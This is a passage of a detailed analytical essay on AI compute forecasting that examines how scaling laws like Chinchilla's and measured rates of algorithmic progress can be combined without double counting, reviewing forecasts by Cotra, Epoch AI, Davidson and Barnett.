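The calculation so far has held performance fixed, and under the scaling law, Gopher's performance should have taken two to four times less compute than Gopher used. Holding model size fixed gives an increase instead. By DeepMind's estimates, a model with Gopher's 280 billion parameters should train on 5.9 trillion tokens, which would take 17 times as much compute as Gopher used.

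Cotra's neural network anchors fix the number of parameters, P, at a median of 3e14. The exponent of 0.8 in her data formula drew heavily on Kaplan's results, and in her 2022 update she accepted that Chinchilla had replaced it with 1. The median is about 1,700 times GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Over that range, data grows by a factor of 390 with the old exponent and 1,700 with the new one, which is 4.4 times more. Compute also rises by a factor of 4.4, because a model of the same size processes 4.4 times as many examples.

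The exponent could easily have changed much more. Kaplan's paper contains two different relations between data and model size (N). The data needed to keep a model from overfitting (learning the quirks of its examples instead of general patterns) grows as N^0.74. Under the paper's advice for allocating a compute budget, data grows only as about N^0.37. Cotra's exponent of 0.8 is close to the first. If she had used the second, switching to Chinchilla would have multiplied the data by about 110 over the same range.

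Even so, 4.4 understates the change, because it assumes that the old and new rules agree at GPT-3's size. For a trillion-parameter network, the median in Cotra's original model was about 160 billion examples, while DeepMind recommends 21.2 trillion tokens in its table, about 130 times more. When someone reran a copy of Cotra's neural network anchor with the higher starting point and an exponent centred on 1, the median requirement rose by about 2.5 OOM. Cotra's range for the exponent was already wide enough to give real weight to values of 1 and above, and a commenter under *[Link] Training Compute Optimal Large Language Models* took this as a reason to care less about DeepMind's result.

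Readers of Cotra's update found it strange that a more efficient way to train models should push her forecast later. One objected that discovering a better method can only make the date earlier, because the old method still works. The reply was that this is true for reaching a target loss but not necessarily for training a model of a fixed size.

The objector accepted the logic but asked why anyone would fix the size. Evolution had to work within tight limits on skull size and the length of childhood. A brain can't double its training data without a longer life or faster senses, so it may be much bigger than a compute-optimal network with the same abilities. On this view, Chinchilla is a reason to lower the estimate of P. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a bigger network learns more from each new example. If learning quickly is a large part of general intelligence, a small network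 that caught up by processing far more text would be a poor substitute.

The objection is right about actual compute requirements, though the reply correctly describes Cotra's model. The least compute that can achieve a given result never goes up when researchers discover a new method, because the old methods are still available, but an estimate of it can. So the increase in Cotra's requirement corrects her earlier guess about how much data a brain-sized network needs, and doesn't show whether training got harder. Her own report also gives the objection some support. Cotra expected researchers to look for designs with fewer parameters for the same computation, because fewer parameters would need less data, yet she based her median on the ratio of parameters to computation in existing networks.

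The algorithmic progress a requirement already contains therefore depends on whether the forecaster fixed performance or model size. Fixing model size still leaves the base year open. The higher requirement is for a better model than the old one, with the same size but more training. If the forecaster believes that transformative AI needs that better model, the new requirement assumes the 2022 way of dividing compute between model size and data, and a developer following Kaplan would need even more compute to match the model. Any multiplier for this improvement in dividing compute should then start in 2022. If the old model would have been good enough, the forecaster should have used Chinchilla to lower the requirement instead. Cotra's update doesn't make clear which of these she had in mind, and the higher requirement made little difference to her overall view. She considered her reasons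 for expecting transformative AI sooner much stronger than those for expecting it later, and moved her median from about 2050 to 2040.

### Which year the law belongs to

The Chinchilla paper appeared in March 2022, but its scaling law mostly describes what DeepMind could already do in 2020. According to *Is the scaling race finally on*, DeepMind had trained Gopher by December 2020 and kept quiet about it for a year. Chinchilla reused Gopher's architecture and most of its training set-up. The main change was the split between model size and data, along with a few smaller changes such as the optimiser.

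Other developers took longer to benefit. By the time the paper came out, several had already spent part of their budgets on models that were too big and trained too little. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* describes how the move from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's then led developers to train smaller models on more data.

A forecaster could defend dating the law by its methods and experiments (2020 or 2021), its publication (2022), or its adoption (2022 to 2023), as long as they date the requirement and the multiplier by the same event. Suppose they date a Chinchilla-based requirement to 2022, when the paper was published, but take the progress multiplier from a comparison of released models. Many developers first released models that used the Chinchilla saving after the paper came out, so A(2022,t) includes that saving. The requirement already includes it too,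 so the forecast counts it twice even though both are labeled 2022.

Starting the algorithmic progress multiplier in 2023 to avoid double counting may cause a larger error than starting it in 2020. At 3x a year, algorithms improved by a factor of 27 between 2020 and 2023. If the scaling law contains only a factor of 2 to 4 of that, starting the multiplier in 2020 counts 0.3 to 0.6 OOM twice, while starting it in 2023 leaves out a factor of 7 to 14, or 0.8 to 1.1 OOM.

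This result depends on measuring the saving at Gopher's scale. With a budget 100 times larger, the saving is 7x to 21x, so the law contains more than half of the factor of 27, measured in orders of magnitude, and 2023 becomes the better starting year. The forecaster would do better to avoid choosing between starting years by counting the gain from the split between model size and data in the compute requirement, and the rest of the progress from 2020 onwards in the multiplier. That requires an estimate of progress that separates out the Chinchilla effect, and a decision about which scale to measure the effect at.

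### What the law leaves out

Whatever year a forecaster picks, several kinds of progress are missing from a Chinchilla-based requirement, because they change something that the law holds constant.

Architecture is the clearest case. DeepMind fitted the law to dense transformers, the standard design, in which every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can be much larger for the same compute. DeepMind's Hoffmann and colleagues mentioned such models as an alternative, along with systems that look up relevant text while they run, but their formula covers neither. In one case, looking up text effectively increased the training data about tenfold.

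Data quality changes the constants too. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues in which better text called for fewer tokens per parameter. D counts tokens regardless of their content, so a developer who filters out junk could reach a lower loss with the same N and D. DeepMind's runs never went through their dataset more than once, so the law doesn't directly show what happens when developers run short of text and start repeating it.

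Developers have also moved away from the law's recommendation on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model. A company with millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more tokens, which costs more to train to the same loss but less to run. Someone comparing released models might mistake this choice for a decline in training efficiency.

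The law also leaves out the gains from post-training, which are large for models released since 2024.

A better formula, however, is not algorithmic progress. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's laws in a formula that mostly predicts losses more accurately than Chinchilla's. In one set of tests, its error was about a third as large for extrapolations to bigger models (0.47 against 1.48), though almost the same at the furthest extrapolation (2.32 against 2.46). A forecaster who switches to such a formula may get quite a different compute requirement, as would one who replaced DeepMind's constants with the refitted ones. But that difference doesn't mean anyone has found a way to train models with less compute. If the new formula describes models trained with the same methods as before, the base year should stay the same, however recent the paper.

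## Whether past rates of algorithmic progress can be projected from a later base year

Starting the requirement and the multiplier from the same year removes the simple double count, but the forecaster still has to decide how fast the multiplier grows. Forecasters usually use a rate measured in the past, such as 3x a year. That works if the past rate came from a steady supply of new methods. If it came largely from one or two big inventions, the projection can go wrong in two ways, one of which is double counting.

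A past rate may be high because it includes a rare invention. Projecting it assumes that researchers will keep producing inventions of the same size. If they don't, the projected rate is too high, but the forecast still doesn't double count progress, because a compute requirement based on 2023 algorithms can't already account for an invention from 2027.

An old invention can also become more valuable as models get bigger. A study of past models may then record progress every year because developers kept training larger models, even if nobody has invented anything since. A scaling law fitted to models that use the invention already includes this benefit at every scale, so a forecast that also includes it in the multiplier counts it twice, even if the base years match.

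### Where 3x a year comes from

The usual source for this figure is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 Epoch AI study with Anson Ho as lead author. The team collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, all on three standard text collections, two from Wikipedia and one from newspapers. The data included the loss, publication date, number of parameters N and number of training tokens D for about 231 models.

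They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and data become more valuable each year:

effective N = N × e^(n × years),

effective D = D × e^(d × years).

Suppose a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2016 model with the same number of parameters N and amount of data D. In the formula, apart from noise, the difference can come only from n and d, the yearly rates at which newer methods make better use of parameters and data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so these improvements raise effective compute at the rate n + d. In the team's preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. From 2014 to 2023, the trend reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000, or 3x a year. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period.

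The formula gives every model of the same date the same multiplier, regardless of its size or who trained it. In his later survey for Epoch AI, Ho called this assumption clearly false, since some labs have better algorithms and data than others, and accepted that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. None of the models in the original study showed a saving of 22,000x, or even 10,000x, and Epoch AI cautioned that recent innovations might do little for much smaller models.

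### An invention that improves with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained old and new designs to look for the inventions behind the 22,000x. They began with a small modern transformer, replaced one part at a time (such as the optimiser or the method of encoding word order) with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts saved less than 2x. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers, saved 7.9x, less than the 21.7x obtained by multiplying the individual savings. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models raised the total to about 76x, leaving a gap of 290x.

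They suspected that some savings grow with scale, so they compared transformers with LSTMs at a range of sizes. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. It was a leading design for language models until transformers, which can look at many tokens at once, replaced it after 2017. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. Both learned from the same web text, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The results fitted these curves, where C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid:

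transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093,

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067.

A transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage widens. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to 2017 compute levels gives a factor of 77.

By 2023, when the typical notable model used about 1.3e22 FLOP, the extended curves and the other savings imply a total saving of 3,360x. This is the product of 352x from the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7x from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6x from everything else. In orders of magnitude, transformers and Chinchilla make up 88% of the total, and both gains grow with scale, unlike most gains from later refinements to the transformer. A transformer with 2017-style parts had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern 0.093, so the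 newer parts save roughly the same proportion of compute at any size.

### How the forecast counts the same gain again

If all research had stopped once transformers were in use, while compute kept growing at its historical 4.1x a year, algorithms would not have improved. But Gundlach and colleagues calculate that continuing to compare the newest transformers with LSTMs would show algorithmic progress of about 63% a year. There would be no measured progress if the same models were compared with earlier transformers.

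A compute requirement based on the Chinchilla law already assumes a transformer. If the law gives 1e32 FLOP, that figure includes whatever advantage transformers have over LSTMs at that scale. A rate of algorithmic progress based partly on comparisons with LSTMs includes the growth of that advantage with scale, so applying the rate after 2023 counts that growth twice.

The two studies allow a rough estimate of how much of the 3x a year might not continue from a later base year. The advantage was 77x at 2017 compute, and six years of growth at 63% a year multiply it by 19. Dividing 22,000 by both factors leaves 15x for everything else.

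| Source of the gain | Total, 2014 to 2023 | Yearly average | Effect of projecting it beyond a 2023 scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to transformers, at 2017 compute | 77x | 1.6x | Assumes new inventions of similar size |
| Growth of the transformer's advantage as compute rose | 19x | 1.4x | Counts the gain twice |
| Everything else | 15x | 1.35x | Assumes that smaller improvements continue |

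In the worked example, an error of 1.4x a year inflates effective compute about sevenfold between 2023 and 2029. Unlike the constant factor of 27 in the plain double count, this error starts at a factor of 1 and grows each year, so checking the multiplier in the base year won't reveal it.

A forecaster might still defend the full 3x a year by arguing that researchers will find new methods whose advantage over 2023 transformers also widens with scale. The requirement would not include those gains, so the forecast would not count them twice. But the growing gap between transformers and LSTMs is poor evidence that researchers will find such methods.

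### How firm the evidence is

The sevenfold figure depends on extrapolating LSTM performance to 1.3e22 FLOP, nearly five orders of magnitude more compute than the largest runs in the comparison used. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, holding the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to about 36,000x. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs, so better settings for large ones could also narrow the gap. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the gap widened within the range the team measured.

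It is also unclear how much of the widening ended up in Epoch AI's rate. A commenter under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* noted that the data after 2018 include models of many sizes from many dates. If later models with the same compute were no better, the fit should in principle show no progress. In practice, later models also tended to use more compute, which makes the effects of compute and publication date hard to separate. Epoch AI tried three versions of its formula that allowed for different kinds of scaling exponents, including exponents that change over time. These versions predicted held-out results about as well as the preferred one, so the data are not enough to determine which is right.

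Epoch AI's estimate for the transformer was far smaller, at 7.2x (interval 3.3x to 46x). Its formula assumes the transformer lowers the reducible part of the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so it can capture little of the widening that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

Ho now accepts that much of the measured progress may come from scaling up a few innovations. He doubts that this is the whole explanation, partly because the evidence for it comes from one set of small experiments and partly because recent models have improved without much growth in training compute.

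### What else "algorithmic progress" includes

Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides algorithmic improvements into five kinds. Byrnes says he is not an expert on training language models, and several of his figures are guesses, but the categories help show which gains a scaling law could already include.

| Kind of improvement | Byrnes's view of its size | Relation to a requirement from the Chinchilla law |
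|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods, such as architecture and optimisers | The transformer, plus probably less than 10x since 2018 | The law includes the transformer and the better split of compute |
| Methods that let models handle long texts | Important, but hard to measure | Mostly outside the law |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Large at first, with a ceiling | Belongs in physical compute |
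| Better training data | Important, size unknown | The law holds data quality fixed |
| Changes in what models can do, such as reasoning training | Not easily expressed as a saving | Outside a pre-training law |

An algorithmic efficiency gain of less than 10x since 2018 works out to about 30% a year, far below Epoch AI's estimate of 3x a year. Byrnes agrees with Gundlach and colleagues that Epoch AI's estimate partly reflects continued benefits from the one-time switch to transformers.

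Tuning for hardware can cause a double count regardless of the base year. Byrnes gives the example of a developer whose chips perform at 60% of their theoretical maximum. When the developer buys more chips, communication delays between them lower the figure to 40%, and engineers then bring it back to 60%. The engineers might reasonably call this a 1.5x improvement. But a forecaster who projects physical compute from spending and chip performance, assuming a constant 60%, has already included their work. Including the 1.5x in the progress multiplier would count it again. Byrnes suspects that this explains part of the 4x a year that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025.

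The cost of matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, shows how much the definition matters. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Nanochat, a recent small model, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes offers a plausible breakdown of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning methods, 2.5x from tuning and 8x from data. In this breakdown, only the learning methods and data reduce the FLOP required. Together they reduce it by 40x over seven years, or 1.7x a year, while the total cost fell by about 2.5x a year.

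Better data may have contributed more to algorithmic progress than better models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations. They compared the results using benchmark scores, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. At 1e19 FLOP, six years of data improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of model improvements reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Model improvements alone amount to 1.24x a year, close to Byrnes's estimate, while model and data improvements together amount to about 1.9x a year.

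A forecaster can credit later data improvements without double counting, but those improvements may not continue at the same rate. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the remaining text repeatedly, which can do more harm than including some poor text. Their 12x figure may therefore overstate the saving at 1e32 FLOP, which would be an error about the rate rather than double counting.

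### Faster progress since 2023

Newer measurements mostly give rates above 3x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of capability to compare models that never took the same tests. It uses families of similar models to estimate how much capability rises with compute, then attributes the remaining improvement to better software. Its main estimate is a sixfold saving in compute each year. According to Epoch AI's survey, the range across model families is 2x to 50x, and two other methods in the same paper give central estimates of 10x and 20x.

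These models are essentially all transformers, so little of the sixfold rate can come from the widening gap between transformers and LSTMs. The rate also includes some post-training and data gains, which the Chinchilla law leaves out. A forecast that starts from a 2023 scaling law is therefore less likely to double count progress if it uses 6x a year rather than the older 3x, even though 6x is higher.

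MIRI's estimate of 16x to 60x a year uses a different measure, which fits a separate trend to each level of capability. The median was 16x a year and a weighted average was about 60x, but individual levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x. A critic argued that two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, inflated the estimate because their developers had used a great deal of compute for the results they got, which makes later models look unusually efficient. Removing both lowered the average to 44x and left the median at 16x. The critic withdrew that objection but still considered the method unreliable.

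Other objections are stronger. Newer models have often had more training aimed at the benchmarks. Reasoning models also do more computation each time someone uses them, so part of the apparent saving in compute is a shift from training to use.

The estimate's biggest limitation for forecasting is that it measures how quickly developers catch up with an existing model. Developers who are catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But whoever builds the first transformative system would have no stronger model to copy. A catch-up rate is therefore likely to be too high for the multiplier in the threshold rule, even if it accurately describes how fast others follow.

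Anthropic's disclosures support the view that recent progress doesn't depend on scale alone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) published a curve showing that the company's pre-training loss has fallen over time. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, a total that includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply there that "most" leaves open whether the largest models used more.

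GPT-4 used about 3e25 FLOP in 2023, so 1e26 is only about three times as much. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, a threefold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by roughly 1.5. Something else must account for most of the improvement in those Claude models. Kaplan's loss curve can't be used to measure how much came from post-training.

One-off gains may still have affected recent trends. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. According to a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Both companies may have got the same boost from reasoning training at different times. If so, a forecaster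 shouldn't treat the two accelerations as the start of a series. The index also reflects growth in compute, so its slope doesn't directly measure the rate of algorithmic progress.

### Choosing a comparison that fits the forecast

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the performance a model must reach. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. The central rate is 0.4 OOM a year, which Epoch AI's direct approach uses as its starting rate. They also showed that the rate in Hernandez and Brown's earlier study could vary about tenfold with the accuracy required.

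Newer methods can save far more compute on a hard target than on an easy one, because older methods can reach an easy target with moderate extra compute but may need an enormous amount for a hard one. A transformative system is a much harder target than anything in the historical data, so past rates of progress could be too low for this projection. This does not by itself mean that a forecast double counts progress. In the extreme case, 2023 algorithms could never reach the target, and neither R(2023) nor the multiplier would have a finite value.

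Nesov raises the opposite concern, that yearly gains may not multiply. He compares them to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after, without its total fruit output rising a thousandfold. A better method of selecting text may help models at first but stop helping once models need far more text. Nesov cites a direct comparison in which six years of refinements to the transformer saved only 5x in total. An opponent replied that the main advances, including transformers, the Chinchilla correction and probably reasoning training, still help at larger scales. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support Nesov, since the combined saving of 7.9x was much less than the product of the individual savings. If he is right, a forecast that compounds a 3x yearly gain over many years overstates the multiplier,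 whatever its base year.

Comparing new methods directly with those of the base year would avoid counting the same gain twice. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate how an AI company could do this. Suppose the company trains its best model of 2026 with 3e25 FLOP. According to its scaling curve for 2025 methods, they would have needed 1e26 FLOP to reach the same performance, so the saving is about 3.3x. The comparison doesn't involve LSTMs, and the 2025 curve already includes whatever those methods gain from the larger scale.

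Davidson then repeats the calculation with the 2026 methods limited to the 1e25 FLOP used in 2025. The 2025 methods would need 2.5e25 FLOP to match them, so the saving drops to 2.5x. He prefers this version because he is asking how fast AI could improve if the supply of compute stopped growing. In an ordinary compute forecast, where training runs keep getting bigger, the 3.3x saving is more relevant.

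Even that figure might be too low for a requirement of 1e32 FLOP. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a mixture-of-experts design saves 1.1x at 1e20 FLOP and 4x at 1e25. If researchers discover such a method after the base year, its growing advantage is real progress that the requirement doesn't include, and a multiplier measured on today's models would miss part of it. Scale dependence can therefore bias a forecast in either direction, since projecting the growing benefits of older methods counts them twice and measuring new methods at too small a scale understates them. Davidson wants AI companies to publish their year-to-year comparisons, which would show how large these effects are at the scale of leading models.

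## How published forecasts handle the base year

A forecast treats the base year correctly if its algorithmic progress multiplier equals 1 in the year whose algorithms the training requirement assumes. Most published forecasts come close. When the years don't match, they are only one or two years apart, which changes effective compute by a factor of about 2 at the forecasts' own rates of progress.

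Epoch AI's 2023 direct approach model is the forecast most likely to count algorithmic progress twice, though the mismatch in its base years may only be a labelling mistake. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model seems to leave progress out, but a 2025 update of it handles the base year consistently. Matthew Barnett, who devised the direct approach at Epoch AI, also published a clearly dated personal estimate of the compute requirement. Some newer forecasts extrapolate measured abilities and have no base year, but a forecaster can still count algorithmic progress twice when using them.

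| Forecast | Requirement (FLOP) | Algorithms it assumes | Year in which the multiplier is 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct approach model | About 1e32 from central inputs | 2023, in a footnote | 2022, in the appendix | Possibly 2.3x counted twice |
| Davidson's takeoff model | 1e36 | 2020 in the report, 2022 in the interactive version | 2022 | Possibly 1.7x left out |
| 2025 update of Davidson's model | 2e32 | 2022 | 2022 | Consistent |
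| Barnett's personal estimate | 1e32 | 2023 | No formula | Depends on the model it goes into |
| Whitfill and colleagues | None | None | None | The trend already includes algorithmic progress |

### From a scaling law to a requirement

Barnett described the direct approach in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*. If nobody can tell an AI system's scientific papers from a scientist's, the system must be at least as good at science as the scientist, because any weakness would let readers tell the papers apart. The training requirement is then the compute needed to train a model whose writing is indistinguishable from human writing over a long enough stretch of text.

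The Chinchilla formula connects this to compute. Part of a model's loss, E, is unavoidable. The rest, L − E, measures how far the model's predictions are from the true distribution of text, and it is also the average evidence that each token gives a judge who is trying to tell the two apart. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% certain has to reach odds of 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.2. One time in ten the judge will stop at the wrong answer, which lowers the average evidence for the right answer to 1.76. An ideal judge therefore needs about

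tokens = 1.76 / (L − E).

For Chinchilla, L − E is about 0.246, and an ideal judge would recognize its text as machine-written after 7 tokens. People need more text, so Epoch AI multiplies this number by a slowdown factor with a median of 53. A person would therefore need about 380 tokens, which is a few paragraphs. The slowdown factor came from an internal poll, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

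A transformative model has to last much longer than that. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the required length runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The middle of that range on a log scale is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers of average length. To fool a person for that long, a model's L − E has to fall to

53 × 1.76 / 21,000 ≈ 0.0044,

which is about 55 times lower than Chinchilla's.

The run that reaches this loss with the least compute has 4e15 parameters and 5e18 tokens, and takes about 1e35 FLOP. These figures come from the same method as the Gopher calculation, with DeepMind's published constants. Epoch AI's correction for the upper bound lowers the compute to about 1e32 FLOP.

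These are central values, and small changes in the inputs change them substantially. Epoch AI gives the exponent β a standard deviation of 0.05. Raising β by that much, from 0.28 to 0.33, lowers the unadjusted requirement by nearly three OOM. Replacing DeepMind's constants with Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted ones lowers it by about 2.6 OOM. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a plain-language guide to the model, also reports that the correction makes the forecast date earlier.

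Only the constants in this calculation depend on the state of algorithms. The amount of text a judge needs and the length of a scientific paper do not depend on training methods. The requirement therefore has the same base year as the models DeepMind trained to fit the law.

### A possible one-year double count

A footnote in Epoch AI's model dates the requirement to 2023 algorithms, but in the appendix the progress multiplier for year t is

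A(t) = 10^(r × (t − 2022)),

apart from a ceiling that makes almost no difference in the early years. The rate r is the product of a base rate, with a median of 0.55 OOM a year, and the adjustment for transformative AI, with a median of 0.66. Multiplying the two gives about 0.37 OOM a year, so the multiplier is already 2.3 in 2023.

The other figures for 2023 are $60 million of spending and 4e17 FLOP per dollar, which give 2.4e25 physical FLOP, close to GPT-4's training compute. The multiplier raises this to 5.6e25 effective FLOP. If the requirement assumes 2023 algorithms, physical and effective FLOP should be equal in 2023, so the model counts one year of progress twice.

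The footnote probably has the wrong year, and the formula is probably right. Epoch AI's calculation doesn't update the constants of the 2022 scaling law to 2023. Barnett dates the results of the direct approach to 2022 algorithms, both in his original post and in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, which also came out in 2023. Combining a 2022 requirement with a multiplier that starts in 2022 doesn't double count algorithmic progress.

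The appendix is also an unreliable guide to the model, for several reasons:

- It calls the starting level of spending S(2022) but describes it as the amount available in 2023. This makes some sense, because the formula sets each year's investment from the previous year's S, but the progress multiplier has no such lag.
- The formula for gains from specialized hardware takes the larger of the projected gain and 250x. Epoch AI describes 250x as a cap, which would require the smaller of the two.
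- Some of the inputs are out of date. The base rate of 0.55 OOM has an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75, which exactly matches the staff poll that Epoch AI replaced in July 2023. The interval for spending growth, 34% to 91% a year, matches one that it replaced that October.

The main text uses a newer base rate of 0.4 OOM a year, which the same adjustment for transformative AI reduces to 0.27. At that rate, the possible double count shrinks to 1.8x. Epoch AI has released the model's code, and the starting year in that code determines the forecast.

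DeepMind had most of the law's methods by the end of 2020. If the law is dated by those methods, a multiplier that starts in 2022 would undercount progress instead of double counting it, because it would leave out some improvements made in between. A labelling mistake seems more likely than a real double count. Even if the double count is real, a factor of 2.3 is small compared with the uncertainty in β.

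Epoch AI's adjustment for the absence of transformative AI so far also mixes base years. It treats past training runs as failed attempts, with one year at 1e25 FLOP, two at 1e23 and eight at 1e17. These figures are in physical FLOP, but the requirement is in effective FLOP. Older runs used worse algorithms, so they should count as smaller attempts in 2022 or 2023 terms. The error should hardly matter, because the adjustment has little effect on requirements near 1e32 FLOP.

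### One requirement with two dates

Davidson's median requirement for AGI, 1e36 FLOP, appears with two different base years. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* and his written report, published by Open Philanthropy, use 2020. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* uses 2022, as does *Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page for the interactive version.

The written report and the results page appear to describe the same simulation. Both have a table of the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, and the percentiles match, including the median of 2.9 years and the 90th percentile of 12.5 years. So the two labels can't both be exactly right, unless rounding hides the difference.

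The 2020 label is more likely to be correct, because Davidson used the same distribution of requirements as Cotra, and hers was for 2020. If he carried it over unchanged into a model whose multiplier starts in 2022, the model compares R(2020) with C(t) × A(2022,t). This omits the algorithmic progress made between 2020 and 2022, which makes the forecast date too late.

On Davidson's assumptions, the error is small. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, which makes the multiplier from 2020 to 2022 about 1.7. The requirement with 2022 algorithms should then be 5.7e35 rather than 1e36. He expected effective compute to grow by 0.4 to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year before AI starts speeding up research, so omitting the factor would delay the forecast by four to seven months.

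Two things could excuse the relabelling. First, Davidson states his requirement only to the nearest order of magnitude, and 5.7e35 rounds to 1e36. He may have made the same approximation elsewhere, where he takes 3e24 FLOP as the largest run so far and counts a run 300 times larger as 1e27 effective FLOP, without adjusting for algorithmic progress since 2020. Second, his definition of 2020 algorithms, like Cotra's, allows for some years of design work, so the requirement might already include part of the actual progress between 2020 and 2022.

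Both excuses are weaker if algorithms improve 3x a year. The requirement with 2022 algorithms then falls to 1.1e35, which no longer rounds to 1e36. Nobody knows how much of that ninefold drop a few years of design work could explain. Someone who raises the progress rate in the interactive model should also decide which year's algorithms the 1e36 is based on.

### Starting from the abilities of current systems

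The 2025 *Takeoff speeds update* lowers Davidson's requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, a drop of almost four OOM in two years. Both figures are labelled as assuming 2022 algorithms, and the reduction comes from a judgement about how much work AI systems could already do in 2024. A reader could easily mistake it for algorithmic progress and suspect a double count, because the model also applies a progress multiplier.

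The update starts with the effective compute of those systems, such as the 5e26 FLOP it gives for Llama 3.1 405B. That is about 17 times the model's physical compute, or 2.6 years of progress at 3x a year. Meta released the model in July 2024, so the multiplier must have been 1 around the start of 2022, which matches the label. The update estimates 1e27 effective FLOP for OpenAI's o1, using prices as a rough guide to the model's size.

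It then assumes that such systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them takes 6 OOM of effective compute. About 5.3 OOM of that remain at 2.5%, which is a factor of 2e5, so full automation would take 1e27 × 2e5 = 2e32.

Call that remaining factor G. The requirement is

R(2022) = G × C(2024) × A(2022,2024),

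where C(2024) is the physical compute of the 2024 system. The threshold rule then becomes

C(t) × A(2022,t) ≥ G × C(2024) × A(2022,2024).

The multiplier from 2022 to 2024 is on both sides, so it cancels:

C(t) × A(2024,t) ≥ G × C(2024).

The forecast depends only on how far the 2024 systems had to go and how fast effective compute grows after 2024.

Skipping the conversion would have counted a factor of 17 in algorithmic progress twice. A system with 1e27 effective FLOP used about 6e25 physical FLOP. Multiplying the physical figure by G gives a requirement of 1.2e31 FLOP, which assumes 2024 algorithms. The interactive model's multiplier would still have started in 2022, so it would have included the progress from 2022 to 2024 again.

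The cancellation also requires the conversion and the simulation to use the same rate of algorithmic progress, which they do in the update's main forecast. In Davidson's model, each doubling of research input produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. The update raises the growth of research input to 2.4x a year. Since 2.4^1.25 is about 3, algorithms in the simulation improve about 3x a year, the rate the conversion assumes.

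One of the update's intermediate results doesn't meet this condition. To show the effect of each change separately, the update also runs the model with the lower requirement but Davidson's original growth rates. Those rates imply a multiplier of only about 2 by mid-2024, whereas the requirement includes a factor of 17. This run therefore leaves out about 8x of progress, so its date is too late. Checking only the base years would not reveal the problem, because the requirement and the multiplier both start in 2022.

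The harder question about the update is whether AI in 2024 could automate 2.5% of research tasks. If the true figure were 0.25%, G would be much larger and the date later. Correcting the base year would not fix this error, because the error would be about AI's abilities.

### Comparing 2022 FLOP with 2023 FLOP

Barnett's personal estimate of the requirement is centred on about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 OOM. He reached it by lowering the direct approach's distribution by a few OOM, because that distribution is an upper bound. In the same article, Epoch AI gives the direct approach's results with 2022 algorithms, but the change from 2022 to 2023 accounts for only a small part of the reduction.

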